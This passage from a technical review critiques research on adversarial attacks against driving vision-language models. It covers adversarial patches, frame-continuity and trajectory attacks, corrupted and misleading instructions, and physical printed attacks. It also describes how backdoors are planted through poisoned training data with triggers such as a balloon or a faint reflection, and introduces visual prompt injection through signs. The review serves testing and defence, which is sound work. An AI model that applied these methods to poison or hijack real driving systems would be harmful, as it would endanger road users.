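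The samples are also small. Each cell in the table is based on five runs of 8 to 12 frames, and neighbouring frames look much alike. Fernandez and colleagues also counted how often the models recommended the unsafe action with no patch present, but they don't report the figure. If a model recommended accelerating in 30% of the clean frames, an ASR of 60% would mean the patch added only 30 percentage points. An ordinary advertisement in the same place would have been a useful second control.

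Still, every patch worked more than half the time on models it was not made for. Combining the predictions of the three VLMs was only a partial defence, as the attacks still succeeded 58% to 64% of the time.

### Attacking a video's continuity

Driving models often receive several frames at once, so an attacker can also target the relation between frames. Bin Jahlan and colleagues attacked recorded video this way in two stages. The first stage changes the regions around detected objects so that each frame no longer matches a description of the scene. The second stage changes the regions where objects have moved so that the features of consecutive frames become less alike. The researchers computed the changes on two public surrogate models, TCL for single images and LanguageBind for video, without access to the target models' weights.

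The tests used 800 videos from the BDD100K driving dataset and 85 scenes from nuScenes. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent after the first stage and after both stages.

| Target model | BDD100K | nuScenes |
|---|---|---|
| Video-LLaVA | 32.6 → 71.0 | 57.6 → 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 45.0 → 84.2 | 64.7 → 96.5 |
| Dolphins | 46.9 → 46.2 | 37.6 → 47.1 |

It is hard to judge danger from these figures because of how Bin Jahlan and colleagues defined success. They counted an attack as successful when the answers before and after it shared fewer than half of their combined distinct words. If an attack changes the answer from "The car slows for a pedestrian" to "The vehicle brakes because someone is crossing", only one of the twelve distinct words is shared, so the attack counts as a success although the meaning has not changed. If the answer changes from "The light is red so the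 car must stop" to "The light is green so the car must go", six of the ten distinct words are shared, and the attack counts as a failure although obeying the second answer could kill someone.

The study also lacks two controls that would show how much of the difference came from the attack. The first is repeated runs, because some models word their answers differently each time and the researchers ran each model only once on the original video and once on the altered one. The second is random noise of the same strength as the attack, for which they report no results. A tester could add both controls with little extra work.

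Bin Jahlan and colleagues attribute the gain in the second stage to the loss of continuity between frames. That may be right, but the second stage also further alters images that the first stage has already changed. On the BDD100K dataset, similarity to the original images fell from 0.93 to 0.82 on a standard measure where 1 means identical. To separate the two explanations, the researchers would have to test a single-frame attack with the same total amount of change.

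They also suggest that Dolphins resisted better because it had been trained specifically for driving. However, its answers use a narrower driving vocabulary, and two answers that use the same stock phrases will share more words even if their meanings differ. In the patch study, which defined success as an unsafe recommendation, a patch made for Dolphins succeeded in 76% of frames.

### Attacking the planned path

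Measuring the planned trajectory avoids the problem of wording. Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, attacked SimLingo, a research VLA, and TransFuser, an older planner that combines camera and lidar. They used recorded frames from CARLA and counted an attack as successful if the predicted path led to a collision, left the road or strayed from the lane by more than a set threshold.

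In this attack, an encoder compresses the camera image into a compact code, the attacker alters the code slightly instead of adding noise directly to the pixels, and a decoder turns the code back into a full image. Flow matching, a method for generating images from noise along nearly straight paths, lets the attacker produce each candidate image in one step. The search favours alterations that most disturb the model's internal features in the lower part of the image, where the road is, and in the areas the model attends to. Fifty rounds take almost seven seconds per image on a consumer graphics card.

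Zeng and colleagues call the attack "gray-box" because the attacker needs the gradients of the model's vision backbone but not those of the planner. An attacker could plausibly get these gradients if the vehicle's maker builds on a published vision model, as SimLingo's developers did, but the attack still requires much more access than a black-box attack would.

The next table compares the new attack, AFM, with five existing ones. The first results column covers attacks made directly on SimLingo in daytime scenes, and the other two cover transfer between the models. All figures are success rates in per cent.

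| Attack | Directly on SimLingo | TransFuser to SimLingo | SimLingo to TransFuser |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | 79.5 | 47.2 | 8.4 |
| PGD | 95.5 | 50.7 | 8.4 |
| DiffAttack | 60.0 | 48.4 | 12.6 |
| PerC-AL | 71.4 | 45.8 | 3.4 |
| NCF | 32.3 | 45.0 | 8.6 |
| AFM | 87.1 | 46.7 | 12.8 |

With direct access to the model, even FGSM's single gradient step made SimLingo's path unsafe in about four scenes out of five. AFM did less damage than PGD, but its images stayed much closer to the originals, with a similarity of 0.96 compared with 0.80 for PGD. AFM's success rate at night was 86%.

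The figures reported by Zeng and colleagues don't support their description of the transfer as robust. AFM's success rate dropped from 87% on SimLingo to 13% when the attack was transferred to TransFuser. In the other direction, all six attacks had success rates between 45% and 51%, regardless of how well they had worked when made directly for SimLingo. NCF, which shifts an image's colours, succeeded more often by transfer (45%) than by direct attack (32%). This pattern suggests that much of the 45% has little to do with the attacks. SimLingo might, for instance, plan poorly even on unaltered images from TransFuser's dataset. Running it on those images would show whether it does.

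Transfer was therefore much weaker here than in the patch study, where it succeeded in more than half of the frames. The two studies differ in both the attacks and the models. A patch can use any colours within its rectangle, while AFM has to keep the whole image looking natural. The patches were transferred between three VLMs that answer in text, while AFM was transferred between a VLA and a planner that also had lidar data, which the attack did not change. Developers cannot apply a transfer rate from one study to another pair of models, so they have to measure it on the model that will go into the car.

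Zeng and colleagues also ran the attacks in closed loop on ten simulated routes, altering one frame in ten. SimLingo completed every route when it was not attacked, but only 17% of the distance on average under AFM. Under NCF, the weakest attack on recorded frames, it completed none of the distance because the car did not move. A ranking of attacks by their success on recorded data can therefore change completely once the model controls the car.

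### Whether VLMs are naturally more robust

These results seem to contradict *On the Natural Robustness of Vision-Language Models Against Visual Perception Attacks* (MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues, 2025), which found that VLMs withstand attacks far better than conventional perception networks. Several Clemson University researchers worked on both this study and the patch study, so a difference between laboratories does not explain the apparent contradiction.

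MohajerAnsari and colleagues fine-tuned six VLMs for three tasks, which were naming a traffic sign, choosing whether to steer left, right or straight on, and finding a car in an image. They then tested the VLMs and conventional networks against three known attacks: a shadow cast on a sign, a dirty-looking patch on the road, and camouflage paint on a vehicle. The conventional network for signs fell from 94.9% accuracy to 55.8%, the one for steering from 90.9% to 50.5%, and the one for finding cars from 97.0% to 62.3%. The fine-tuned VLMs lost on average about 13, 8 and 5 percentage points on the same tasks, and the largest loss for any VLM was under 16 points.

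The difference comes mainly from which models the attacks were designed for. MohajerAnsari and colleagues took all three of their attacks from earlier research on conventional networks and do not describe adapting any of them to the VLMs. Their results show that an attack built for one family of models transfers poorly to another. Fernandez and colleagues optimised each patch on a VLM, with thousands of queries, and found that it transferred well to other VLMs. These findings are compatible, and the weak transfer between SimLingo and TransFuser is consistent with both.

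The tasks also differ. The VLMs were fine-tuned on thousands of examples of the exact question in the test, and two of the three tasks had a short list of possible answers. NVILA, the best of these models, got 99% of the clean steering images right, and its accuracy barely fell under attack. Dolphins, OmniDrive and LeapVAD had to recommend an action in a changing scene, which leaves more room for error. The VLMs' robustness might come partly from this narrow training, so a fair comparison would keep the task fixed while changing the attack.

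An earlier study from the same university shows how easily the choice of attack images can favour one type of model. *A First Look At Employing Large Multimodal Models Against Autonomous Vehicle Attacks* (Aldeen, MohajerAnsari and colleagues, 2024) tested VLMs and conventional networks on generated images that resemble traffic signs but are not real ones. The VLMs recognised them as fakes 82.5% of the time on average, compared with 37.8% for the conventional networks. However, the researchers had kept only images that fooled one of those conventional networks, ResNeXt, with high confidence. On genuine signs, ResNeXt was right 99.5% of the time and the VLMs only 70% to 79%, so part of the VLMs' success against fakes may have come from a general tendency to reject signs.

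The measurements in the robustness study are compatible with the attack studies, but they do not show that "natural robustness" is a general property of VLMs. To test that claim, researchers would have to optimise the shadow, the road patch and the camouflage against the fine-tuned VLMs, with the same query budget they allow against conventional networks. Until someone does, a developer can reasonably use a VLM as a second check against old attacks, but should expect an attacker who knows about the VLM to prepare for it.

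Adversarial training, which adds attack examples to the training data, is the usual way to harden a model. In MohajerAnsari and colleagues' test with traffic signs, it raised the conventional network's accuracy under attack by 13 points but reduced its accuracy on clean images by more than 20. The VLMs' clean accuracy changed by less than 3 points. A developer who uses this defence has to repeat the clean tests and should search for new attacks on the hardened model, because it was trained on the old attack images.

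### How an attacker plants a backdoor

An attacker plants a backdoor during training, so the trigger can be an everyday object, and nobody needs to calculate a special pattern when the car approaches.

Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, considered a driving system whose VLM comes from an untrustworthy supplier. In their attack, BadVLMDriver, the supplier uses an image generator to add a trigger object to ordinary road scenes, and a language model to rewrite the matching answers so that they recommend a dangerous action. The supplier then trains the VLM on each altered scene together with the original scene and its safe answer. Because the two scenes differ mainly in the trigger object, the model learns to connect that object with the dangerous answer and otherwise behaves normally.

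Ni and colleagues tested backdoors in two vision-language models, using five triggers (a traffic cone, a football, a balloon, a rose and a fire hydrant) and two behaviours, sudden braking and sudden acceleration. When a pedestrian held a red balloon, the model recommended accelerating in 92% of cases. In real-world data without the trigger, the false activation rate was 0.3%. If that rate applies to each decision and the model makes one decision per second, a false activation would occur every five or six minutes on average. A long test drive would probably reveal a fault, but it would not identify the balloon as the trigger.

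The 92% refers to the VLM's written decision. In the systems that Ni and colleagues have in mind, a conventional planner converts that decision into steering and speed, and it might block a decision to accelerate towards a person. A tester has to check separately whether it does.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*, used a trigger that is harder to see and a behaviour that is harder to recognise as an attack. They poisoned 10% of the training images from DriveLM, a set of questions about driving scenes, by adding a faint reflection of an object, as if from glass or water, to the front camera's image. They also added a long, irrelevant opening to the matching answers, either a promise of a funny story or a fake notice about a software update. The trained model then began its answers with long, irrelevant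 text whenever the reflection was present.

They tried six reflected objects on two models. The table shows how often the model produced the irrelevant opening when the reflection was present.

| Model | Opening | Average ASR | Range across objects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) | Story | 5% | 0% to 22% |
| Qwen2-VL (2 billion parameters) | Update notice | 32% | 12% to 46% |
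| LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion parameters) | Story | 21% | 13% to 28% |
| LLaMA-Adapter (7 billion parameters) | Update notice | 34% | 22% to 43% |

The attack is much less reliable than BadVLMDriver, and with some objects it failed completely. It is meant to delay the model by making its answers longer. In one example, LLaMA-Adapter's average answer grew from 177 words to 229, about 30%. Liu and colleagues measured word counts, not reaction times, and the effect on a car depends on the car's design. In a model like Alpamayo, which generates its reasoning before its trajectory, extra text would delay the trajectory. A fixed limit on the length of the reasoning would prevent much of the harm.

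The answer that followed the rambling could still be correct, so a test that scores only correctness could pass this model even if the test images happened to contain the trigger. Testers should record each answer's response time and token count, and investigate sudden increases.

### Why clean tests miss a trigger, and how to look for one

A clean test set measures how often a model fails in scenes like those in the set, but an attacker chooses a trigger that such scenes hardly ever contain. If a pedestrian with a red balloon appears in one recorded scene in a million, a test of 20,000 scenes has about a 2% chance of including one. Even if the scene did turn up and the model failed, the tester would see a single error among many and have no reason to suspect sabotage. Enlarging the test set does not help much, since the attacker can always choose a rarer trigger.

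**Data provenance checks** examine the training data. The developer records where each image and answer came from and who changed it, and compares the files with their originals. Reading a random sample can also be effective. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, 10% of the images were poisoned, and every poisoned answer began with obviously irrelevant text. A person who read 30 randomly chosen answers would have had a 96% chance of seeing at least one poisoned answer. If the attacker had poisoned 0.1% of the data and that had been enough to plant the backdoor, a person who read 100 answers would have had less than a 10% chance of seeing one.

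Provenance checks are weaker against the supplier in Ni and colleagues' scenario, who delivers finished weights and may never show anyone the training data. A digital signature can prove that the weights have not changed since the supplier signed them, but not that they were free of backdoors when signed. The buyer therefore needs access to the supplier's training records or has to retrain the model from a source it trusts.

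**Trigger searches** examine the finished model. One method inserts many everyday objects into recorded scenes, using the same kind of image editor as the attacker, and compares the model's decision with and without each object. Software can run the 100,000 comparisons needed to test a thousand objects in a hundred scenes. But if the trigger is a pair of objects, each scene requires testing almost 500,000 pairs. A search for objects would also miss a faint reflection, unless the tester had thought to include reflections.

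The other method uses the optimisation from the start of this section to search for one small pattern that pushes the model towards the same dangerous output in many different scenes. If the model has a backdoor, a weaker or smaller pattern than usual may be enough. With a sign classifier, the tester can repeat the search for every class of sign. A VLM can produce almost any sentence, so the tester has to choose a short list of dangerous outputs, such as sudden acceleration, and might leave out a behaviour like rambling.

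A pattern that fools a model does not prove that someone planted a backdoor. Fernandez and colleagues found a single patch that, between 64% and 70% of the time, fooled three vision-language models with no known backdoor. The tester therefore needs a comparison model with the same architecture and a trusted training history. If the suspect model can be fooled by a much smaller pattern than the comparison model can, the tester has reason to re-examine the suspect model's training data. A search that finds nothing rules out only the triggers and outputs it covered.

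## Attacks tested in closed-loop simulation

An attack that changes a model's output on a recording may have little effect on a moving car if the model corrects the car's path from the next images, or it may push the car further and further off course. A closed-loop test shows which happens, provided the simulator is realistic enough.

### How the test works

The tester compares two drives that start in the same way. The tester loads a scene into the simulator, fixes the route, weather, traffic and random seed, and lets the model drive undisturbed. The tester then resets the scene and lets the model drive again under attack. Each step of the second drive runs as follows:

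1. The simulator renders the images that the car's cameras would capture from its current position. If the attack is a poster, it appears in these images.
2. If the attack is on the text, the tester alters the command.
3. The model produces a trajectory or a decision.
4. The car follows the start of that trajectory for a fraction of a second, while the other road users move too.
5. The simulator records the car's position and any collision, and the next step begins from there.

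A simple equation shows why the same disturbance can fade or grow. Let *e* be the car's sideways error, *d* the error that the attack adds at each step, and *k* the share of the existing error that the model corrects:

*e*(next) = (1 − *k*)*e* + *d*

Suppose the attack adds 5 centimetres of error per step. If the model corrects a fifth of the error at each step, the error levels off at *d*/*k*, or 25 centimetres, and the car stays in its lane. If the model corrects nothing, the error reaches 2.5 metres after 50 steps. If the unfamiliar view makes the model steer further away, so that *k* is −0.1, the error passes 8 metres after 30 steps.

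The direction of the disturbance matters too. If an attack pushes the car 5 centimetres left or right at random in each frame, the pushes partly cancel. A model that corrects a fifth of the error per frame then typically ends up about 8 centimetres off its path, instead of the 25 it would reach if every push went the same way. A poster that always pushes the car in one direction is therefore more dangerous than random typing errors with an equally large effect per frame.

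Four studies apply this design, or part of it, to models that use language. Teymoorianfard and colleagues corrupted the text that Alpamayo receives, and *ICR-Drive* tested altered navigation instructions. In *Comparative Analysis of Patch Attack on VLM-Based Autonomous Driving Architectures*, Fernandez, MohajerAnsari and colleagues (2026) placed patches beside a simulated road. Zhang and colleagues built threatening traffic scenes for BENCH2ADVLM. All four compare the results with undisturbed driving but measure harm differently.

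| Study | Models | What the tester changes | Measure of harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teymoorianfard and colleagues | Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 | Spelling and form of the text | Extra distance from the human driver's path |
| *ICR-Drive* | LMDrive, BEVDriver | Wording or meaning of the route instruction | Lower driving score |
| Fernandez and colleagues | Dolphins, OmniDrive, LeapVAD | Picture on an advertising panel | Unsafe recommendations |
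| Zhang and colleagues | DriveLM, Dolphins, EM-VLM4AD, OmniDrive | Traffic scene | Lower success rate and driving score |

### Corrupted text and Alpamayo's path

Teymoorianfard and colleagues tested Alpamayo 1 and 1.5 in open loop on 195 recorded samples and in closed loop on 50 clips in AlpaSim, NVIDIA's research simulator. In the open-loop test, an attack succeeded if any of up to 100 tries per sample increased the average distance between the predicted path and the human driver's path by more than 1 metre compared with clean text. The closed-loop test used one random corruption per step, and an attack succeeded if the car was more than 0.5 metres further from the human driver's position than in the clean run for at least four consecutive steps. The table gives the trajectory attack success rates (ASRs) in per cent, including closed-loop results with stricter thresholds.

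| Test | Threshold | Alpamayo 1 | Alpamayo 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open-loop | 1 m | 33.6 | 11.5 |
| Closed-loop | 0.5 m | 72 | 48 |
| Closed-loop | 1 m | 58 | 34 |
| Closed-loop | 3 m | 32 | 20 |

Part of the rise from 34% to 72% comes from the lower threshold, so it does not show that letting the car move doubles the danger. At 1 metre, the closed-loop figure for Alpamayo 1 is 58%. Even that figure is not directly comparable with the open-loop 34%, because the tests use different scenes and measure success differently. In the open-loop test, the attacker can choose the best of 100 tries, which raises the ASR. But that test averages the error over the whole predicted path, so a path that drifts steadily away from the human's has to end about 2 metres off to count. In the closed-loop test, the car only has to stray for four steps at any point in the drive, and earlier errors can add to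 later ones.

Most closed-loop deviations that lasted four consecutive steps also lasted eleven. When Teymoorianfard and colleagues required the longer duration, the ASR fell only from 72% to 68% for Alpamayo 1 and from 48% to 40% for Alpamayo 1.5. Alpamayo 1.5 did better in both settings, which the researchers credit to the reinforcement learning NVIDIA added to its training.

The study does not compare two drives with clean text, even though Alpamayo's outputs vary between runs when the text is identical. The car might stray 0.3 metres in one clean drive and 0.9 metres in another. If the tester had corrupted the text in the second drive, that 0.6-metre difference would have counted as a successful attack. Teymoorianfard and colleagues subtract the clean run's deviation to avoid counting natural variation, but the difference between two random results is still random. A tester could drive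 each clip twice with clean text and report how often the second drive meets the success condition.

Natural variation between runs is unlikely to explain everything, because it would not by itself produce two trends seen in open loop. The trajectory ASR for Alpamayo 1 rose with the length of the text, from 15% at 12 tokens to 34% at 29 and 53% at 51, and with the strength of the corruption, from 25% at the mildest setting to 39% at the strongest. But the 25% might include many samples in which the path would have changed anyway, and 100 tries with clean text would show how many.

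How realistic the attack is depends on which text it changes. The main experiments corrupt the system and user text, which is 29 tokens long, the same as Alpamayo's default prompt. A speech recogniser would not garble a fixed prompt that a carmaker stores in the software. Navigation commands are a more plausible target, and corrupting them gave similar results for Alpamayo 1.5, with a trajectory ASR of 12.4% in open loop.

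### What fifty clips can show

Another 50 clips from the same kind of driving would probably give a different ASR from the 72% measured for Alpamayo 1, so the result needs a confidence interval. The Wilson interval works well for small samples. For a measured share *p* in *n* clips, its limits are

[*p* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)] / (1 + *z*²/*n*)

where *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With 36 successes in 50 clips, the interval runs from about 58% to 83%. For Alpamayo 1.5, with 24 successes, it runs from 35% to 61%.

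Alpamayo 1.5 is probably more robust, even though the two intervals overlap slightly. The difference between the models is 24 percentage points, with a 95% interval of roughly 5 to 43 points if the two sets of results are treated as independent. The size of the advantage is therefore very uncertain. If both models drove the same clips, comparing them clip by clip could narrow the interval.

Small samples can easily miss rare failures. In closed loop, both models always produced some reasoning. But if a failure doesn't occur in 50 independent clips, its true rate could still be almost 6%, because at that rate there is a 5% chance of seeing none. Estimating an attack success rate of 72% to within 5 percentage points would take about 310 clips.

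These intervals account only for random variation in which clips were drawn. They do not correct for a missing control or an unrealistic simulator, and they are valid only if the clips are a random sample of the driving the tester cares about. Counting frames instead of clips would make the intervals misleadingly narrow, because consecutive frames from one drive are not independent tests.

### Changed reasoning, changed paths and collisions

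Corrupted text changed Alpamayo's written reasoning far more often than its trajectory. Teymoorianfard and colleagues used a language model to divide each explanation into the important object, its relation to the car, the implied risk and the planned action, and to score how much the meaning had changed. In open-loop tests, the reasoning as a whole changed enough to count as a successful attack in 84% of samples for Alpamayo 1 and 42% for Alpamayo 1.5. The corresponding figures for the trajectory were 34% and 12%.

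The path also sometimes shifted a lot with little change in the reasoning. The weak correlation between the two does not prove that the reasoning has no influence on the path, because a model can give a different explanation and still take the same action. For example, it might slow down for a cyclist instead of for the car behind the cyclist. A tester could measure the influence directly by keeping the images and the command fixed, replacing the explanation with one that calls for a different action, and checking whether the path changes to match.

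The closed-loop figures for reasoning need more care because the study gives two conflicting sets and does not explain the discrepancy. The text gives ASRs of 48% to 62% for Alpamayo 1 and 40% to 44% for Alpamayo 1.5. The table of results for different durations gives 78% to 90% and 76% to 82%, respectively, at the standard setting of four steps. Closed-loop results are also hard to interpret, since a different explanation may be correct once the car has drifted to a different place.

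Teymoorianfard and colleagues also looked for explanations that at least doubled in length, because the model's delay grows in proportion to the number of reasoning tokens. They found these in 25% of open-loop samples for Alpamayo 1 and 10% for Alpamayo 1.5. Explanations disappeared altogether less often, in 5% and 9% of samples respectively.

Few of the successful attacks led to a crash. In open loop, successful trajectory attacks raised the collision rate of the predicted paths by 5.8 percentage points for Alpamayo 1 and 10.7 for Alpamayo 1.5. These rates cover only the samples in which the attack succeeded, about 66 and 22 of the 195, so the increases amount to about four extra collisions for Alpamayo 1 and two or three for Alpamayo 1.5. The researchers suggest that reinforcement learning makes successful attacks more dangerous, but so few collisions are weak evidence for that.

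In closed loop, the attacks on Alpamayo 1 caused about three or four additional collisions in 50 clips. Four collisions would give a confidence interval of 3% to 19%. Some failures also came 0.4 to 1.3 seconds earlier on average under attack. Alpamayo 1.5 often left the road even with clean text, and did so less often under some attacks. The researchers rightly do not count this as a benefit of the attack, since a model that already drives badly in a scene can fail in another way when disturbed.

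### Instructions with a false meaning

Teymoorianfard and colleagues also gave the models correctly spelled malicious text, which had little effect. The average path error was 0.93 metres with neutral text and between 0.84 and 0.88 metres with the malicious versions. The reasoning changed by no more than 0.19 on a scale from 0 to 1. When the researchers corrupted the spelling of the malicious text, the attack success rates were about the same as for corrupted neutral text.

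The study does not quite establish the odd result that Alpamayo is immune to harmful commands but vulnerable to typing errors. The results for clean malicious text are averages without a search, while those for corrupted text come from the best of up to 100 tries. A fair comparison would allow the attacker 100 different malicious wordings. The models may also ignore the meaning of text in general, including legitimate requests. A tester can check this by giving a valid command and seeing whether the car follows it.

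*ICR-Drive* found the opposite for two models trained to follow navigation instructions. LMDrive and BEVDriver drove routes in CARLA with the original instructions and then with four kinds of altered ones: reworded instructions, vague ones that omit details such as the direction of a turn, ones with typing errors, and misleading ones that claim authority and contradict the route. Templates produced eight versions of each kind. The route, weather, traffic and random seed stayed the same.

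The driving score combines the share of the route the car completes with penalties for collisions and traffic offences. The best possible score is 100. The table gives average scores on a short and a full set of routes.

| Instruction | LMDrive, short | LMDrive, full | BEVDriver, short | BEVDriver, full |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 70.4 | 35.6 | 70.2 | 48.9 |
| Reworded | 55.5 | 40.8 | 61.2 | 43.3 |
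| Vague | 55.2 | 28.5 | 60.4 | 31.3 |
| Typing errors | 56.0 | 45.1 | 69.7 | 42.8 |
| Misleading | 36.8 | 31.2 | 37.7 | 34.7 |

On the short routes, misleading instructions lowered both models' scores by more than 30 points. The contrast with Alpamayo probably arises because LMDrive and BEVDriver depend on the instructions to know where to turn, whereas Alpamayo's default prompt is not a list of directions.

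The results for the full routes are much less stable. Typing errors raised LMDrive's score by 9.4 points, and rewording raised it by 5.1. There is no obvious reason for misspellings to help, so differences of this size may be due to chance. Fixing the random seed doesn't prevent this, because one slightly different turn changes what the car encounters afterwards. Repeated drives with the original instructions would show how much the score varies by chance. Vague and misleading instructions lowered the score for both models on both sets of routes, and the project's summary of *ICR-Drive* likewise describes both as consistently harmful on the full routes.

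A lower driving score also does not necessarily mean more dangerous driving. With vague instructions on the full routes, BEVDriver completed 32% of the distance instead of 60%, while its infraction score rose from 0.82 to 0.95, which means fewer penalties. However, a car that covers about half the distance has fewer opportunities to collide with anything. If the direction of a turn cannot be determined from the instruction, the safest response might be to stop or ask, but either would lower the score. With misleading instructions, a car may turn safely onto the wrong road, and if the command comes from the owner, obeying it could be correct. Testers therefore have to state who may change the route before they count obedience as a failure.

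Teymoorianfard and colleagues propose a simple defence against corrupted text. A program converts the text to lower case, removes symbols, tidies the spacing and replaces misspelled words with close matches from a small vocabulary. The defence adds almost no delay. For Alpamayo 1, it cut the open-loop ASR for the reasoning as a whole from 83.6% to 42.8%.

The remaining 42.8% could have two causes. The program may fail to restore some of the text, or Alpamayo's reasoning may vary that much over 100 tries even when the text is correct. The study does not separate the two, although it would be easy to test how often the program recovers the original text. The researchers acknowledge that the defence doesn't address attacks through the camera, changes of meaning, or attackers who adapt to it. Someone who knows the vocabulary could choose misspellings that the program corrects to the wrong word.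 Even without an attacker, the program might replace an unusual street name with a similar-looking command word.

### Patches that change advice but do not move the car

The patch comparison by Fernandez and colleagues uses the same three VLMs and the same two scenes, a pedestrian crossing and a highway, as their earlier transfer study. This time, the researchers also report how often the models gave the unsafe recommendation in baseline tests. The table gives the percentage of frames with an unsafe recommendation, and the baseline covers both scenes.

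| Model | Baseline | Patch at crossing | Patch on highway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dolphins | 3.8 | 73.1 | 79.2 |
| OmniDrive | 5.1 | 71.8 | 75.6 |
| LeapVAD | 6.3 | 68.4 | 81.7 |

The models seldom made these errors without the patch, but the study again lacks a control with an ordinary advertisement.

As in the transfer study, the researchers score recommendations rather than the car's movements, and they give no collision rates. The difference matters at the crossing, which the car approaches at 30 km/h, because the same recommendations could lead to a safe stop or a collision, depending on whether the car had followed them. For example, a model might recommend accelerating until the car is 10 metres from the pedestrian, and then recommend braking. If the car had stayed at 30 km/h, braking at 6 metres per second squared would stop it in 5.8 metres, ignoring any delay. If it had instead accelerated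 at 2 metres per second squared from 25 metres away, it would be travelling at 41 km/h at the 10-metre mark, would need 10.8 metres to stop and would hit the pedestrian.

The distance at which the patch works matters more than the average over all frames. OmniDrive had the lowest ASR over both scenes combined, at 73.5%, but the highest between 10 and 25 metres, where patches at the crossing succeeded in 82% to 91% of cases. LeapVAD was more resistant at close range, with ASRs of 45% to 62.5% between 3 and 7.5 metres.

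Fernandez and colleagues found that the unsafe advice lasted for 6.2 to 7.8 consecutive frames on average, or more than three seconds. They conclude that requiring several frames to agree before the car acts would not stop the attack. That is plausible for the crossing, but the highway figures are hard to reconcile. At 85 km/h, a car travels almost 12 metres between frames, so unsafe advice lasting 7.8 frames would span at least 80 metres. Yet the researchers report that attacks failed at 30 metres or more.

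The patches also reduced how often the models mentioned the pedestrian in their descriptions of the scene, from 92% of frames to 21% for Dolphins and from 95% to 48% for LeapVAD. With the patch, LeapVAD gave the unsafe advice in 68.4% of frames, so in at least 17% it both mentioned the pedestrian and recommended the unsafe action. This suggests that a correct description doesn't guarantee a safe decision. However, the researchers counted mentions by searching for words such as "crossing", so a sentence about an empty crossing could count as a mention of the pedestrian.

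### Threatening scenes and hostile manoeuvres

An attacker can also endanger a car without tampering with its input, by the way they drive another car. A tester can imitate this by programming a simulated vehicle to cut in or brake suddenly. Adaptive stress testing, an older method cited in *ICR-Drive*, searches step by step for a sequence of such events that leads to a failure. The search resembles an optimised attack on an image, except that the changes have to obey the physics of traffic.

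Zhang and colleagues used the tested model's own answers to design difficult scenes for it. For 220 standard CARLA routes, they asked the model what was happening, what might influence the next few seconds and what the car should do. A general-purpose model combined the answers into a description of a threat, and a scene generator turned this into a simulation. The resulting 220 threat scenarios were based on what the tested model identified as important, so they may leave out dangers that it failed to detect.

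The models completed so few standard routes without a violation that threats could lower their scores only slightly. The best combination, OmniDrive with the language model LLaMA-3-8B as its translator, completed 13% of standard routes without a violation and 9.9% of threat scenarios. By contrast, SimLingo completed every route before Zeng and colleagues attacked it, so the sharp drop in its performance under attack was easy to see. Before running a closed-loop attack test, a tester should check that the model can complete most of the routes undisturbed.

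The size of the drop in BENCH2ADVLM is also doubtful. Zhang and colleagues state that the driving score fell by 26.1% on average, but the sixteen pairs of scores in their tables give an average of about 13%. Each of the sixteen threat scores also equals the standard score reduced by a whole-number percentage and rounded to two decimal places. OmniDrive's score, for example, fell by 26%, from 42.43 to 31.40. Averages of repeated simulation runs would almost never produce this pattern in all sixteen cases, and the paper does not explain it. The finding that these VLMs drive poorly in closed loop does not depend on the threat scores, but readers would need the data from the individual runs before relying on the measured effect of the threats.

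Testers who use hostile traffic have to separate the model's mistakes from crashes that no driver could have avoided. Suppose two cars are travelling at 20 metres per second and the one in front brakes as hard as it can. If the tested car brakes equally hard after a delay of half a second, the gap shrinks by 10 metres. If a hostile car cuts in 8 metres ahead and brakes this way, the model therefore cannot avoid a collision unless the tested car can swerve. With a delay of 0.1 seconds, the gap shrinks by only 2 metres, so the same manoeuvre is a fair test because the model could avoid the collision by braking. Testers can run every scenario with a simple reference driver that brakes fully as soon as the gap starts to shrink. If the reference driver avoids a collision that the tested model does not, the scenario has revealed a weakness in the model.

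## Physical tests with signs, drones and small vehicles

In a simulator, an attack reaches the camera exactly as the tester designed it. On a road, the attacker has to print it, and the camera captures the print from a distance, at an angle, in changing light and often for only a moment. Researchers have measured how much of the attack's effect remains, but mostly on small robots.

### From an image file to a printed sign

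*Emerging Threats in Deep Learning-Based Autonomous Driving* (2022) names three requirements for a physical attack. The attacker must be able to make it as a real object, it can cover only part of the scene, and it has to keep working as conditions change. Distance alone can defeat it. If a camera's focal length is *F* pixels, letters of height *H* at distance *d* appear in the image with a height of

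*h* = *F* · *H* / *d*

With a camera focal length of 1,000 pixels, 10-centimetre letters on a sign are 20 pixels high at 5 metres but 5 pixels at 20 metres. Viewing the sign from 60 degrees to the side halves their apparent width. Moving closer makes the letters larger but increases motion blur. At 50 km/h and an exposure of 10 milliseconds, a sign 3 metres to the side blurs by about 1 pixel at 20 metres and 4 pixels at 10 metres.

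An attacker can prepare for this by optimising the average result over many random conditions instead of the result on one image:

maximise the average over *t* of *L*(*f*(*t*(*x*, *δ*)), *y*)

Here *t* is a random combination of changes, such as scaling, blurring or a shift in brightness, that the attacker applies to the scene *x* containing the printed pattern *δ*. *Beyond Crash* (2026) describes patches made this way and shown to a small vehicle on a phone screen. The vehicle's end-to-end driving model received a command to go straight, but its steering followed the patches as they switched between left, straight and right. The vehicle completed the whole sequence in both test environments.

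Some papers report "physical" attacks without printing anything. In *Off the Rails* (2026), the "physical patch" results for generative planners come from recorded drives. They still show how much the restrictions on a patch weaken the attack. A single patch that had to work across scenes lowered the driving score of one planner, GTRS-Dense, by at most 3.3%, while unrestricted changes to the image degraded it substantially.

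### CHAI and visual prompt injection

Visual prompt injection is text placed in the scene, such as on a sign, that a model treats as an instruction. Ordinary lettering should survive printing better than a pattern that depends on exact colours. In *CHAI* (short for "command hijacking against embodied AI"), Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025) developed an automated search for such text. They presented the work at SaTML 2026, a conference on secure machine learning.

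Burbano and colleagues assume an attacker who can put a sign in the camera's view but cannot touch the vehicle or its software. The attacker has no access to the model's weights, but can query the model beforehand and knows its task and its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions). They argue that system prompts often leak or appear in product documentation. That is plausible for a robot built on a public model, but less so for a carmaker's own distilled model, which outsiders may be unable to query.

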